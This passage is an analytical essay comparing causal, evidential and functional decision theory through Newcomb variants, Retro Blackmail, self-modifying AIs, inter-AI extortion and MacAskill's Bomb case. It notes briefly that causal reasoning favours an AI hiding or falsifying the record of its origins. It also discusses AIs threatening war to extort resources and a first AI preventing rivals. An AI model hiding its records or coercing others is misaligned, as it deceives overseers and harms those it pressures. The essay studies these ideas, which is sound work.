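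An agent could also value keeping commitments for its own sake. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* discusses the tendency to act the way one would have committed to acting. It treats this tendency as something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than as part of a theory of rational choice. A causal agent that cared enough about such cooperation could leave $1,000 behind and still follow CDT, because cooperating would be one of the things it wanted. In the asteroid case, it would have to value this cooperation more than even a small increase in the Earth's chance of survival.

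## Changing the decision rule after the prediction

An agent that learns of the scan only afterwards can still edit its own code. The Predictor is so accurate that it probably foresaw any such edit, but a causal agent does not treat this as a reason to turn itself into a one-boxer in the hope of finding box B full. It takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what the Predictor foresaw, and the same is true of the edit.

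### What a late change costs

Rewriting the agent's decision rule after the prediction can't affect the contents of the boxes, so a causal agent evaluates the rewrite as it evaluates one-boxing. Becoming a one-boxer costs it T, or $1,000, whatever its credence q that box B is full. It would therefore pay up to $1,000 to prevent the rewrite, although it would have paid up to $979,000 for the same rewrite before the scan.

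In the asteroid case, changing the decision rule after the prediction lowers the chance of saving the Earth by 0.1(1 − q), the same amount as leaving the weak deflector behind. The reduction is 9.9 percentage points for an agent that expected to take both boxes, and close to zero for one that is almost certain box B is full.

Precommitment, which Schwarz compares to turning one's future self into an automaton, is no better. Locking the weak deflector away after the prediction only ensures that nobody will use it.

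### Why an evidential agent needs no repair

If the Predictor is 99% accurate about what the agent finally does, an evidential agent that rewrites itself as a one-boxer on the morning of the choice should be 99% confident that box B is full, and should expect $990,000. But it would expect the same amount if it left its code alone and took one box, so it shouldn't pay even $5 for the rewrite. A causal agent that has its own reason to take one box, such as a suspicion that it is inside the Predictor's simulation, doesn't need the rewrite either, because it can act on that reason with its existing code.

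An evidential agent that is about to see inside box B needs to change its decision rule first, because otherwise it would take both boxes whatever it saw. Suppose the Predictor has filled the box and left, and someone will open the lid in an hour. Adopting a rule of taking only box B, whatever it contains, is still evidence that the Predictor foresaw one-boxing. By evidential reasoning, the change is worth $979,000 until the lid opens, and afterwards it would cost $1,000. The agent therefore has to change its rule before it learns what the box contains, whereas a causal agent would have reason to change only while it could still affect the prediction.

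Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of blackmail that exploits this. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can perfectly predict the AI's decisions learns whether the scandal is real, then sends the AI a message asking for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message explains all this. An evidential agent that receives it will pay, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

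An agent in the habit of paying expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. One that always refuses expects to lose only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Before the message arrives, an evidential agent would therefore pay up to $99.6 million to become one that refuses. After reading the message, it would turn down the same change because it would regard the change as evidence of a scandal. A causal agent favors refusing at both times, because paying cannot prevent a scandal.

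### Where the cut-off falls

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a causal agent has to precommit before the Predictor examines it. Waiting until just before the Predictor fills the box is too late, even though the contents are not settled until then. Suppose the Predictor scans the agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and the Predictor fills box B on Wednesday. Box B is still empty on Tuesday, but the rewrite has no effect on what will go into it, because the Predictor will work from Monday's scan.

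If the Predictor scanned the agent again on Wednesday morning, or read the agent's announcement of its conversion, the rewrite would affect the box. Whether the rewrite has an effect depends on whether it can causally influence the information the Predictor uses. That information may already be out of date when the Predictor obtains it. A Predictor that steals a January backup in June learns what the agent was like in January, and a change the agent made in March does not alter the backup.

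This has an odd result when two Predictors make the same forecast from different records. For example, an agent might rewrite its own code at 7:00. One Predictor copies the code at 6:59 and works out what it will become, while the other copies the new code at 7:01. Both may know exactly how the agent will behave. Yet at 7:00 a causal agent has reason to become a one-boxer towards the Predictor with the later copy and to remain a two-boxer towards the other.

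A Predictor might also know what every decision rule recommends but be unable to tell which rule an undecided agent will settle on. Its forecast for that agent would then be no better than chance, so a late conversion would not even be evidence about what is in box B, and evidential reasoning would also favour taking two boxes. The agent can reasonably hope that the Predictor foresaw the conversion only if the Predictor could foresee how the agent would choose a decision theory.

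### A rule with a date in it

If the agent expects to meet other Predictors later, rewriting its decision rule can still affect their predictions, though it is too late to change what is in today's boxes. Suppose the agent is certain to face one more standard problem, with a fresh scan, and has a credence of 0.01 that today's box B is full. The table shows what a causal agent expects from each rule.

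| Rule installed after today's scan | Today's boxes | Later boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| One-box always | $10,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if the scan came after the rewrite | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |

A general conversion is far better than keeping CDT. It would be worthwhile even if the chance of a later problem were only slightly above 0.1%, because the agent gives up $1,000 now for a possible gain of $979,000. But a rule that contains a date is $1,000 better than a general conversion, because the agent gets the later million and also today's box A.

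The general conversion is less attractive if the Earth is at stake both times, because the Earth must survive today's asteroid to meet the next one. With q at 0.01, an agent that keeps CDT gives the Earth a chance of 0.109 × 0.109, or 1.2%, of surviving both. Always taking one box gives it a chance of 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.0%. By causal reasoning, a general conversion would therefore do slightly more harm than good, and it would do better than keeping CDT only if at least two more asteroids were coming after today's. The dated rule gives the Earth a 10.8% chance of surviving both.

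Soares and Fallenstein describe the dated rule in general terms. A causal agent that can rewrite itself at time t should install a rule that always does what would have been best according to the causal consequences as they stood at t. In the notation of Lewis's formula, the agent chooses a complete plan π, which covers every situation it might meet, so as to maximize

EU(π) = Σ P(K) × U(K and π)

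Here P(K) is the agent's credence at t in K, a hypothesis about what depends causally on the plan the agent adopts at t. Forecasts that draw on information from after t depend on the plan. K holds fixed any forecast that draws only on earlier information, because the plan can't affect it. After t, the agent follows the plan and never recalculates.

Yudkowsky, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, uses the name Son-of-CDT for the rule that a causal agent would install in itself. If the agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m., the new rule treats correlations that arise later much as FDT would, and earlier ones as CDT would. Hardly anyone would propose this mixture as an account of rational choice.

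That description assumes the agent expects to meet only beings that respond to what it does. If it expected to meet someone who pays agents only if they choose an option solely because it comes first alphabetically, it might install a rule to choose that way. So Son-of-CDT can differ between agents, depending on the future each expects.

### Whether self-modification is enough

Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion forum, have argued for years about whether the dated rule is good enough. Those who think so point out that a causal agent can work out which rule will serve it best and switch to it. If it switches before any Predictor has scanned it, the exception for old scans may never matter. Every agent behaves imperfectly while it is being built, and it seems harsh to hold that against it later.

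A further argument is that a causal agent would not write the exception at all. A Predictor that examines the code at 6:59 can see that the agent will convert at 7:00, so an agent that converts completely will find box B full. The reply is that a causal agent holds the contents of the box fixed when it compares the rules, so it counts the exception as worth an extra $1,000. If it took the Predictor's foresight into account as the argument requires, it would already be taking one box.

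Part of this disagreement is about what the agent can choose. If it must either keep CDT or become a one-boxer in every case, the table shows that it will become a one-boxer as long as it expects at least one later problem. If it can write any rule it likes, it will add the exception. An observer of many such agents would find that the exception loses money when the first Predictor can foresee the rewrite. Agents that convert completely average $990,000 from each of the two Predictors, or $1,980,000 in total, while agents with the dated rule average $1,001,000 in total.

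It makes no difference whether the agent edits itself or builds a successor and hands over its resources. Suppose an AI follows causal decision theory and wants as many paperclips as possible. If the Predictor will examine the successor before filling the box, the AI will build one that always takes one box, because that successor would end up with more paperclips. If the Predictor has already made its forecast from the original AI, building a successor can't change what is in the box, so the AI will prefer one that takes both boxes.

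In the comments on Carlsmith's essay about controlling the past, a reader called Dweomite imagines two believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who realize that they should commit now to one-boxing in case they ever meet a Predictor. They then see that their commitment should cover the whole class of such problems, and after a lot of mathematics they arrive at something close to FDT without ever doubting CDT. Another reader, dxu, replies that Alice and Bob would still take both boxes if the Predictor had made its forecast before their conversation, even if it had foreseen how the conversation would go. In dxu's view, a causal agent therefore cannot fully repair itself.

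In the same comments, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of a CDT agent as not caring about anything outside its causal future. As time passes, more events drop out of that future, and the agent in effect stops valuing them. Installing Son-of-CDT prevents further losses but does not restore what the agent has already lost. On this view, the dated rule is stable because an agent that treats the older forecasts as beyond its concern has no motive to change its mind about them later. A causal theorist would object to the word "caring", since a two-boxer wants the million as much as anyone and only denies that it can do anything to get it.

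### Carlsmith's control over the past

Carlsmith rejects the cut-off altogether. In his Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, whatever one program writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's, even if they are light-years apart. He supposes that the program was copied on Monday and the agent chooses on Friday. If someone then ran an untouched backup of Monday's program on Friday's inputs, it would do exactly what the agent did. In this sense, he thinks, the agent decides on Friday what Monday's program was always going to do.

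Carlsmith does not mean that the agent changes the past. Monday's program has the same output all week, and nobody can change it. But in a deterministic world the future is fixed too, and people still regard themselves as choosing what they will do. He sees no reason why this kind of control should extend only forwards. He thinks the case for cooperating with one's copy is as good after the copying as before it, so he need not say that the agent should have committed itself earlier.

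Accepting much of this doesn't require saying that one copy controls the other. Two calculators given the same sum show the same answer because they carry out the same calculation, even though neither affects the other. Likewise, an agent and its backup may make the same choice because a single way of deciding produces both. This makes the whiteboards less mysterious, but a causal theorist can accept it and still take both boxes. Both sides agree that the choices will match, but they disagree about whether an agent should treat the backup's choice as something that varies with its own.

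Both sides favour committing in advance, so Carlsmith suspects that some of the dispute is only about whether to call the later act "rational". That is plausible when the agent can commit before anyone predicts its behaviour. But when it can change its decision rule only after the prediction, the two sides recommend different changes, and the agent's money or the fate of its planet may depend on which one it makes.

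### Retro Blackmail

The exception for old forecasts matters because blackmailers, not just Newcomb's Predictor, can take advantage of it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* describes a near-perfect predictor who threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs the predictor a little, so he makes it only if he foresees payment. A victim who could commit in advance to refusing would never receive the threat.

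Soares and Fallenstein's version, which they call Retro Blackmail, removes the opportunity to commit early enough. It proceeds as follows:

1. An honest researcher obtains the original source code of a wealthy AI. The researcher has also written a virus that would do $150 million of damage to the AI and the same to the researcher.
2. The AI learns of this and has a chance to modify itself.
3. The researcher, who knows that the AI had this chance, forecasts what it will do, and releases the virus only if confident that it will pay.
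4. If the researcher releases the virus, the AI can have it deactivated by paying $100 million.

Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. At the second step, the AI must decide whether to install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. The table shows what it would lose in each case.

| | Researcher forecasts refusal and does nothing | Researcher forecasts payment and releases the virus |
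|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | $0 | $150 million |
| Decline the patch | $0 | $100 million |

Declining the patch is never worse than accepting it and sometimes better, so it weakly dominates, as two-boxing does in the asteroid case. The researcher has not yet made a forecast, but will base it on what an agent with the original code would do, and the AI cannot change that code by modifying itself now. Declining therefore looks right to a causal agent, even though the researcher still has the virus.

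If b is the agent's credence that the researcher will release the virus, the patch costs it b × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent can consistently set b to 1. If it is going to decline the patch, it can infer that a copy running the original code would also decline, so the researcher will expect payment and release the virus. They calculate that such an agent would pay up to $49 million to avoid the patch. It would then pay the researcher $100 million, bringing the total to $149 million, just $1 million less than the damage the virus would have done. If its credence were 0.5, it would pay up to $25 million to avoid the patch.

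An agent disposed to install the patch would lose nothing, because the researcher would see from the original code that it was going to protect itself and would leave the virus alone. A researcher who cared only about the average result would need to be more than 60% confident of payment, since they would gain $100 million if the AI paid and lose $150 million if it refused. Soares and Fallenstein's researcher dislikes risk and would want to be more confident than that.

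The researcher does not force the AI to do anything at the second step. A causal agent notices and corrects some weaknesses in its own design, such as its readiness to two-box in future problems. It does not count its readiness to pay as a weakness, because it calculates that removing it would have no benefit and might do harm. Letting the AI modify itself a year earlier, before the researcher had heard of it, would not help, because the original code describes the AI as it was when it was created. The cut-off for influencing a prediction based on that code is therefore the AI's first moment of existence.

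A causal theorist can say that the AI was unlucky, like Joyce's Rachel, who never had a million dollars available to her. It chose the cheaper option at each step, and the researcher singled it out because of its original code. But Newcomb's Predictor gives money away, whereas the researcher makes $100 million from every AI of this kind. People therefore have a motive to look for such agents and steal their code, just as someone selling losing bets has a motive to look for buyers who follow causal decision theory. So this weakness is likely to cost more in practice than a willingness to take both boxes does.

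If the researcher forecasts by running a detailed simulation, causal reasoning may favour the patch. Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulated copy, and suppose that it cares about the real AI's money and expects its other version to decline the patch. Installing the patch saves $100 million if the agent is simulated and costs $50 million if it is real, so it is worthwhile when 100s > 50(1 − s), or s > 1/3. At s = 1/2, the patch is worth $25 million on average. A researcher who wants to avoid this can read the code without running it, since seeing that the AI follows CDT may be enough to make the forecast.

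Unlike the AI, its builders act before its original code exists, and their decisions cause that code to be what it is. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends building agents that refuse to pay, although it recommends that an agent already facing the virus pay. If blackmail of this kind is a serious possibility, even a builder who is convinced of CDT therefore has a causal reason to give the AI a different rule from the start.

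### Surrendering 99% of everything

Contributors to the LessWrong debates have also considered this weakness on a much larger scale. In their example, a powerful AI, perhaps built by a distant civilization, expects to meet other AIs eventually. It modifies itself so that if it ever meets one descended from a causal agent, it will start a war that destroys both unless the other hands over 99% of its resources. It does this only because it has worked out that such an AI would surrender.

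A causal agent that meets this rival will keep 1% of its resources if it surrenders and nothing if it fights, so it surrenders. It could have installed a rule of never surrendering long before they met. But the new rule cannot prevent the threat if the rival bases its expectations on the agent's original code. By causal reasoning, the agent then gains nothing from the rule if the rival makes no threat, and loses its last 1% if the rival does. The agent therefore does not install the rule, and remains open to losing 99% of its resources to protect the 1% it might be left with.

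An agent that was unsure of CDT might install the rule as a hedge. Suppose the damage threatened is H, the demand is D, and the agent is sure that it will receive the threat if it stays as it is. By causal reasoning, becoming an agent that refuses costs H − D. By evidential reasoning it saves D, because it is evidence that the original code leads to refusal and that there will be no threat. If e is the agent's credence in EDT, it should make the change when eD > (1 − e)(H − D), which simplifies to

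e > 1 − D/H

The threshold is one third for Retro Blackmail and 1% for the demand of 99%. Larger demands are easier to resist, but this offers little protection. An agent with 5% credence in EDT will arm itself against a demand for 99% of its resources, but a rival that knows this can demand 94% instead, which the agent will not arm itself against.

The same kind of threat can arise when two agents divide money. Suppose one agent proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything if it refuses. If the responder has made itself refuse anything below $9.99, a causal proposer will offer $9.99 and keep a cent. The proposer would rather have committed itself first to offering only $5, but if the responder has already used the proposer's original code to predict what it would do, the proposer will regard that commitment as useless.

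The rival does not need to work out which agents descend from a causal agent, because its threat is profitable only against agents that will surrender. A causal ancestor matters only if it left its descendants willing to surrender. If ancestry alone were enough, every agent might be open to extortion, including those that follow FDT, because perhaps some human who reasoned causally built the first AI or was an ancestor of whoever did. But an agent whose builders made it refuse from the start is a bad target, whatever its builders thought about Newcomb's problem.

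### How likely such a rival is

The most direct reply is that the first very powerful AI may have no rivals. It would then have time to replace CDT before any adversary existed, and if it could also prevent anyone from building a competitor, no one would be left to threaten it. Someone who thinks a good outcome depends on preventing dangerous competitors anyway may conclude that the choice of decision theory makes little further difference. This reply is weaker if several developers have comparable systems at the same time. It also doesn't cover civilizations elsewhere in the universe, which an AI might meet at any point and which might have made their commitments long before.

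For the threat to work, the rival must also know how the causal agent started out, and the agent must believe that the rival has bound itself to fight. To verify this, the agent could supply a secure device that records the rival rewriting itself, and then check the record. But the agent would then know about the threat in advance, so it could commit itself to refusing before it hands over the device. A rival that will look at the agent's current code before taking the final step would then have a reason to stop.

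A sufficiently powerful rival might learn the agent's code without any cooperation. In principle, it could work out the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, then simulate history until the agent's builders switched it on. This seems far-fetched. If physical events are partly random, as quantum mechanics suggests, the same starting point leads to many histories, and the rival would have to find the one it lives in. Stolen files or published research are more likely sources of the code. An agent that expects this danger can try to hide or falsify the record of its origins, and CDT strongly favors doing so. If the agent succeeds, the rival cannot tell whether a threat would work.

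Some people think that an AI is safer if it ignores old predictions. A causal agent will not sacrifice anything now for the sake of what someone predicted before it existed, which makes its behaviour easier to anticipate. Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, illustrates what the alternative might involve with the example of someone who reads about prison camps in the First World War and hopes that the guards were kind. Human beings resemble one another, so being kind today might be very slight evidence that the guards were kind too, and that person might try to improve the camps by treating people well now. Carlsmith does not endorse this and advises against acting on such reasoning where it looks foolish by ordinary standards. An AI that took such reasoning seriously might do far stranger things than a person would.

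A more limited design could gain some of this safety without the risk of extortion. If an AI has a narrow task, considers only events close to it in space and time, and cannot freely rewrite itself, it will probably never deal with a rival of the kind described, so CDT may work well enough. The danger is greater for an AI that people intend to leave in charge of humanity's future.

For such an AI, let r be the chance that it will someday meet a rival that can make the threat work. The expected loss from choosing CDT is then 0.99r of everything the AI controls. Choosing another rule is also risky, because nobody has yet specified the alternatives completely, and a mistake in one of them could be catastrophic too. If r is one in a thousand, CDT is the safer choice only if the alternative adds more than about a 0.1% chance of losing everything. Nobody can estimate either number with much confidence,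 but the stakes give a builder good reason to try before writing any original code that a rival could later find.

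## Evaluating the algorithm instead of the act

A builder could install functional decision theory (FDT), a rule that does not refer to any date. An agent that follows FDT chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. The Predictor made its forecast by modelling the same algorithm, so when the agent considers one-boxing, it also supposes that the Predictor forecast one-boxing. The agent therefore does not need to rewrite itself, even if it meets the Predictor long after the scan.

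Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, while a causal agent asks which physical act would. FDT combines two older proposals. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, from 2010, the agent chooses as if it controlled the result of an abstract computation. In the updateless decision theory that the computer engineer Wei Dai described in 2009, the agent selects a policy, which assigns an act to everything it might observe, and ranks policies using the credences it had before it observed anything. Gauthier's account of rational plans and Meacham's cohesive decision theory lead to many of the same choices.

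### What depends on the algorithm's output

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the function the calculators compute. They treat causal dependence as a special case, since what a scribe copies from one display also depends on the sum. If both calculators are pink, that is only a correlation, because the second would still be pink if the first one's owner had bought a green calculator instead.

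A CDT agent holds fixed whatever does not causally depend on its act, while an FDT agent holds fixed whatever does not subjunctively depend on its algorithm's output. The two theories' graphs of Newcomb's problem have the same shape, but the agent intervenes at a different node in each.

| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the act | predisposition → act → payoff | algorithm's output → act → payoff |
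| Route to box B | predisposition → prediction → box B → payoff | algorithm's output → prediction → box B → payoff |
| What the agent sets | the act | the algorithm's output |
| What changes as a result | the payoff from box A | the act, the prediction, box B and the payoff |

A causal agent intervenes on its act and cuts the link from the act's causes, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on its algorithm's output, which affects both the act and the prediction. At p = 0.99, the FDT agent values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. In the asteroid case, the values are 0.99 and 0.109. Evidential decision theory gives the same values, and they don't change after the scan. The FDT agent therefore makes no exception for old forecasts, as Son-of-CDT does, and needs no modification to refuse payment in Retro Blackmail.

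One might object that an agent that is sure it will one-box should also be 99% confident that box B is full, and so should take box A too. But to consider taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose that its algorithm has a different output, in which case the Predictor would probably have forecast it and left box B empty. The agent thinks it would be a mistake to imagine its choice changing while a good model of that choice stays the same. It doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time.

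FDT and EDT give different advice when a correlation does not come from the agent's algorithm. If a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, the lesion does not model that algorithm, so an FDT agent treats its risk of cancer as fixed and smokes, as a CDT agent would. For the same reason, it would not pay the researcher whose message makes paying evidence that there is no scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lesion case is a poor test because it works only if agents do not know their own desires.

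In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented FDT as a solution to counterexamples they considered fatal to both older theories. The title comes from a story Gibbard and Harper used. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He may flee to Aleppo, but Death has perfectly predicted where he will be. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. A causal agent has reason to flee if it expects to stay, and to stay if it expects to flee. An FDT agent sees that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the $1,000.

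Suppose someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1, which would give it an even chance of choosing a city where Death is not waiting. An agent that follows FDT or EDT buys the coin. A causal agent that thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city already gives itself a 50% chance of survival in each, so it declines, although it knows that without the coin it is certain to die. Schwarz, who reviewed FDT for a journal, replies that causal theorists mostly deny that CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong in cases like this. His own version, in which the agent keeps revising its credences as it deliberates, does not obviously make the coin worth buying.

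### When both boxes are transparent

Suppose the agent can see inside both boxes, and the Predictor fills box B only if it forecasts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The Predictor has to forecast how the agent would respond to a particular observation. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a Predictor that only forecast the final act could not be reliable about an agent that takes one box if box B is empty and both if box B is full.

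The agent looks and sees a million dollars. CDT and EDT both tell it to take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Under FDT it takes only box B. It does not use what it sees to raise its credence that box B is full to 1. It uses the observation to identify which output it is settling, namely what its algorithm does when it sees a full box. It then averages over everything the Predictor might have done. At p = 0.99, and assuming that the agent takes box A if box B is empty:

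- Leaving box A on seeing a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Taking both on seeing a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an agent who can see the million still gives weight to the possibility that the box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this looks strange but compare it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a hitchhiker who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and one who would not pay expects to lose $990,000. Once in the city, a selfish hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, so both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. The driver foresees this and leaves the hitchhiker behind.

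Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but that people should take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The two problems have the same structure, so Yudkowsky and Soares infer that these intuitions depend on the framing. People may also want to pay the driver out of gratitude, in which case their intuition is a poor guide to what a selfish agent should do.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if it is rational to commit to one-boxing, it must be rational to act as if one had committed. This is close to Gauthier's view of plans, and someone who, like Lewis, assesses an intention separately from the act can reject it. Their other argument is that nobody should expect free information to harm them. An evidential agent would pay not to see inside box B, while one that follows FDT would lose nothing by looking.

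In this version of the asteroid problem, an agent that sees the perfect deflector in box B loses nothing by leaving the weak one in box A, which is then useless. A small change to the Predictor's rule makes the loss enormous. Suppose the Predictor fills box B only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the weak deflector behind on seeing box B *empty*. An agent that follows FDT and finds box B empty then gives up the Earth's last chance, as it would under Meacham's theory.

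### Ranking theories and ranking acts

One could defend such a choice by pointing to how well agents of this kind do on average. In June 2026 Sjölander made that comparison precise with a causal model of Newcomb's problem. The model includes a variable for the agent's decision theory, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. He takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who could make everyone follow a given theory, for example through education, and compares theories by the average payoff that would result.

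Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Following CDT gains each person T from box A and costs ΔM on average from box B. CDT therefore does better when

Δ < T/M

With the standard prizes, CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001. If the Predictor relies on age, sex and past education, which the policy leaves unchanged, Δ is zero and followers of CDT end up $1,000 richer. If it reads eye movements or brain activity that a person's decision theory affects, Δ might be 0.98, and they end up $979,000 poorer. In the asteroid case, where the values of the prizes can't simply be added together, CDT gives the better chance of survival if Δ is below 0.099, assuming that 1% of its followers would find a full box.

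Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition because the theory also affects the prediction. He does not analyse FDT, but he assumes that theories requiring the same act of everyone produce the same forecasts. On that assumption, FDT would score the same as EDT here.

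Sjölander notes that the quantities CDT and EDT maximize compare acts and so cannot rank the theories. His measure is likewise limited, since it ranks the theories a population might hold but does not settle what someone should do in front of the boxes. If the policymaker intervenes after the scan, Δ is zero and the measure favours CDT. Its recommendations match those a causal agent would reach about modifying itself, including the cut-off. A causal theorist can therefore accept every figure in the model and still take both boxes.

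MacDermott and colleagues make the distinction exact by including two variables for the agent in one graph. One is its decision, D. The other is its decision rule, which they write as D with a tilde and which appears here as R. The rule fixes how the agent responds to each observation, and it has an arrow to the decision and a route to the prediction. Writing E for an expected value, U for utility and O for what the agent has observed, the theories calculate:

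- EDT: E[U | D = d, O]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

FDT differs from CDT in two separable ways. First, the agent evaluates a rule without conditioning on what it has observed, which makes the theory updateless. Second, the intervention is logical, so it changes what the source code does wherever it runs, whereas a physical intervention changes the rule in only one machine. The table shows what happens if a theory includes only one of these changes.

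| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B seen full | Prisoner's Dilemma with identical code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT that updates on observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box without an unusual notion of causation, because the decision rule influences the prediction in the ordinary physical graph. But only the rule as it was when the Predictor scanned it has this influence, so a later edit cannot affect the prediction. Updateless CDT therefore selects the rule that would have been best to have before the scan and has the agent follow it afterwards. A defender of FDT can say that the algorithm is an abstract function with no date, so the agent settles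 its output for the scan and the choice at once. This answer relies on the logical reading even in Newcomb's problem, where the physical graph gives the same verdict.

The logical reading also makes FDT harder to apply. An experimenter could estimate the quantities updateless CDT uses by randomly assigning rules to agents before a Predictor examines them, but MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment, even in principle, that would measure the effect of a logical intervention.

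### A bomb in the left box

The drawback of evaluating rules instead of acts is clearest in Bomb, a case from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if they take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she had predicted the agent would take the right box and had therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor.

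Let V be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. A policy of taking the left box leads to that loss only if the predictor errs.

| | Average loss, before the prediction | Loss with the bomb in view |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | V/10²⁴ | V |
| Take the right box | $100 | $100 |

An FDT agent uses the first column and takes the left box as long as V is below $10²⁶. If it values its life at $10 million, this policy costs it a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar on average and saves it $100. A CDT or EDT agent uses the second column and takes the right box. Both sides can accept all four entries, but they disagree about whether an agent that sees the bomb should still follow the calculation from before the prediction.

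Raising the stakes makes this worse for FDT. Suppose the bomb would also kill eight billion people, and the agent values each life at $10 million. The policy of taking the left box then costs $0.00000008 on average. If the bomb would prevent the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate, the average cost is about ten cents. In both cases, an agent following FDT would knowingly destroy humanity to keep $100. FDT would stop recommending the left box only if the bomb would prevent more than 10¹⁹ such lives.

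This depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If she were right 99% of the time, the agent would take the left box only if V were below $10,000. The same formula applies to ordinary blackmail, such as a demand for $1,000 backed by a threat of $1,000,000 in damage. An agent that follows FDT refuses if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than 0.1% of the time, and pays if the rate is higher.

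Critics don't need such an accurate predictor if the policy brings a larger benefit. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone is in a deep sleep. A 99.9% accurate predictor wakes you only if she forecasts that you will cut off your leg thirty years later. If you value being awake even slightly more than your leg, FDT recommends cutting it off when the thirty years are up, although doing so can no longer help you wake up.

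MacAskill thinks functional decision theory's recommendation in Bomb violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks a version for near-certainty would work as well, which would answer the objection that nobody is ever completely certain.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay asks whether the simulation saw a bomb in the left box. If it didn't, the forecast depended only on what the agent would do without a bomb, so the agent can take the left box when it is safe and the right one when it isn't. Updateless reasoning supports that policy. The difficult case arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb. An agent that could not rule out being the simulation might then have a causal reason to take the left box, but the critics stipulate that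 the simulation is not conscious.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that the agent should take the bomb. It argues that people who would do so almost never find a bomb in the box, and it quotes a comment comparing the criticism to calling passengers fools because their plane crashed. The comparison is weak, because the passengers boarded without knowing the plane would crash. MacAskill's agent resembles someone who learns that the plane will certainly crash and boards anyway, because boarding is usually safe.

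A better defence gives a reason why the earlier moment should count. Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, told MacAskill that FDT should maximize expected utility by the credences one starts with in the decision problem. MacAskill replied that if you expected to prefer an avocado sandwich and then discovered that you prefer hummus, avocado would still be the better choice by your original credences, but you should obviously choose hummus. This objection fails because the best policy by the original credences is to taste both and take whichever you like. Following the best policy conflicts with acting on new evidence only when someone has predicted how you would respond to that evidence.

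A defender in the comments adds that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to be in it. On this view, a story about an agent looking at a bomb is incomplete until it includes the far more common cases in which the same policy led to an empty box. Others go further and say that for an agent disposed to take the left box, the scene with the bomb exists almost entirely in the predictor's imagination. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), rejects a similar reply about blackmail. He says that an agent knows it is real, and that nothing it does can make it merely hypothetical. He would pay $1 to avoid being ruined by a blackmailer he will never meet again, because he can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

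The critics seem to be right here. A policy of taking the left box was worth having, but the predictor's error has already deprived this agent of its benefit. Taking the bomb cannot restore that benefit or protect anyone else. A defender can consistently insist that acting rationally means following the best policy, but under that definition the agent in Bomb must give up its life knowing that it will get nothing in return.

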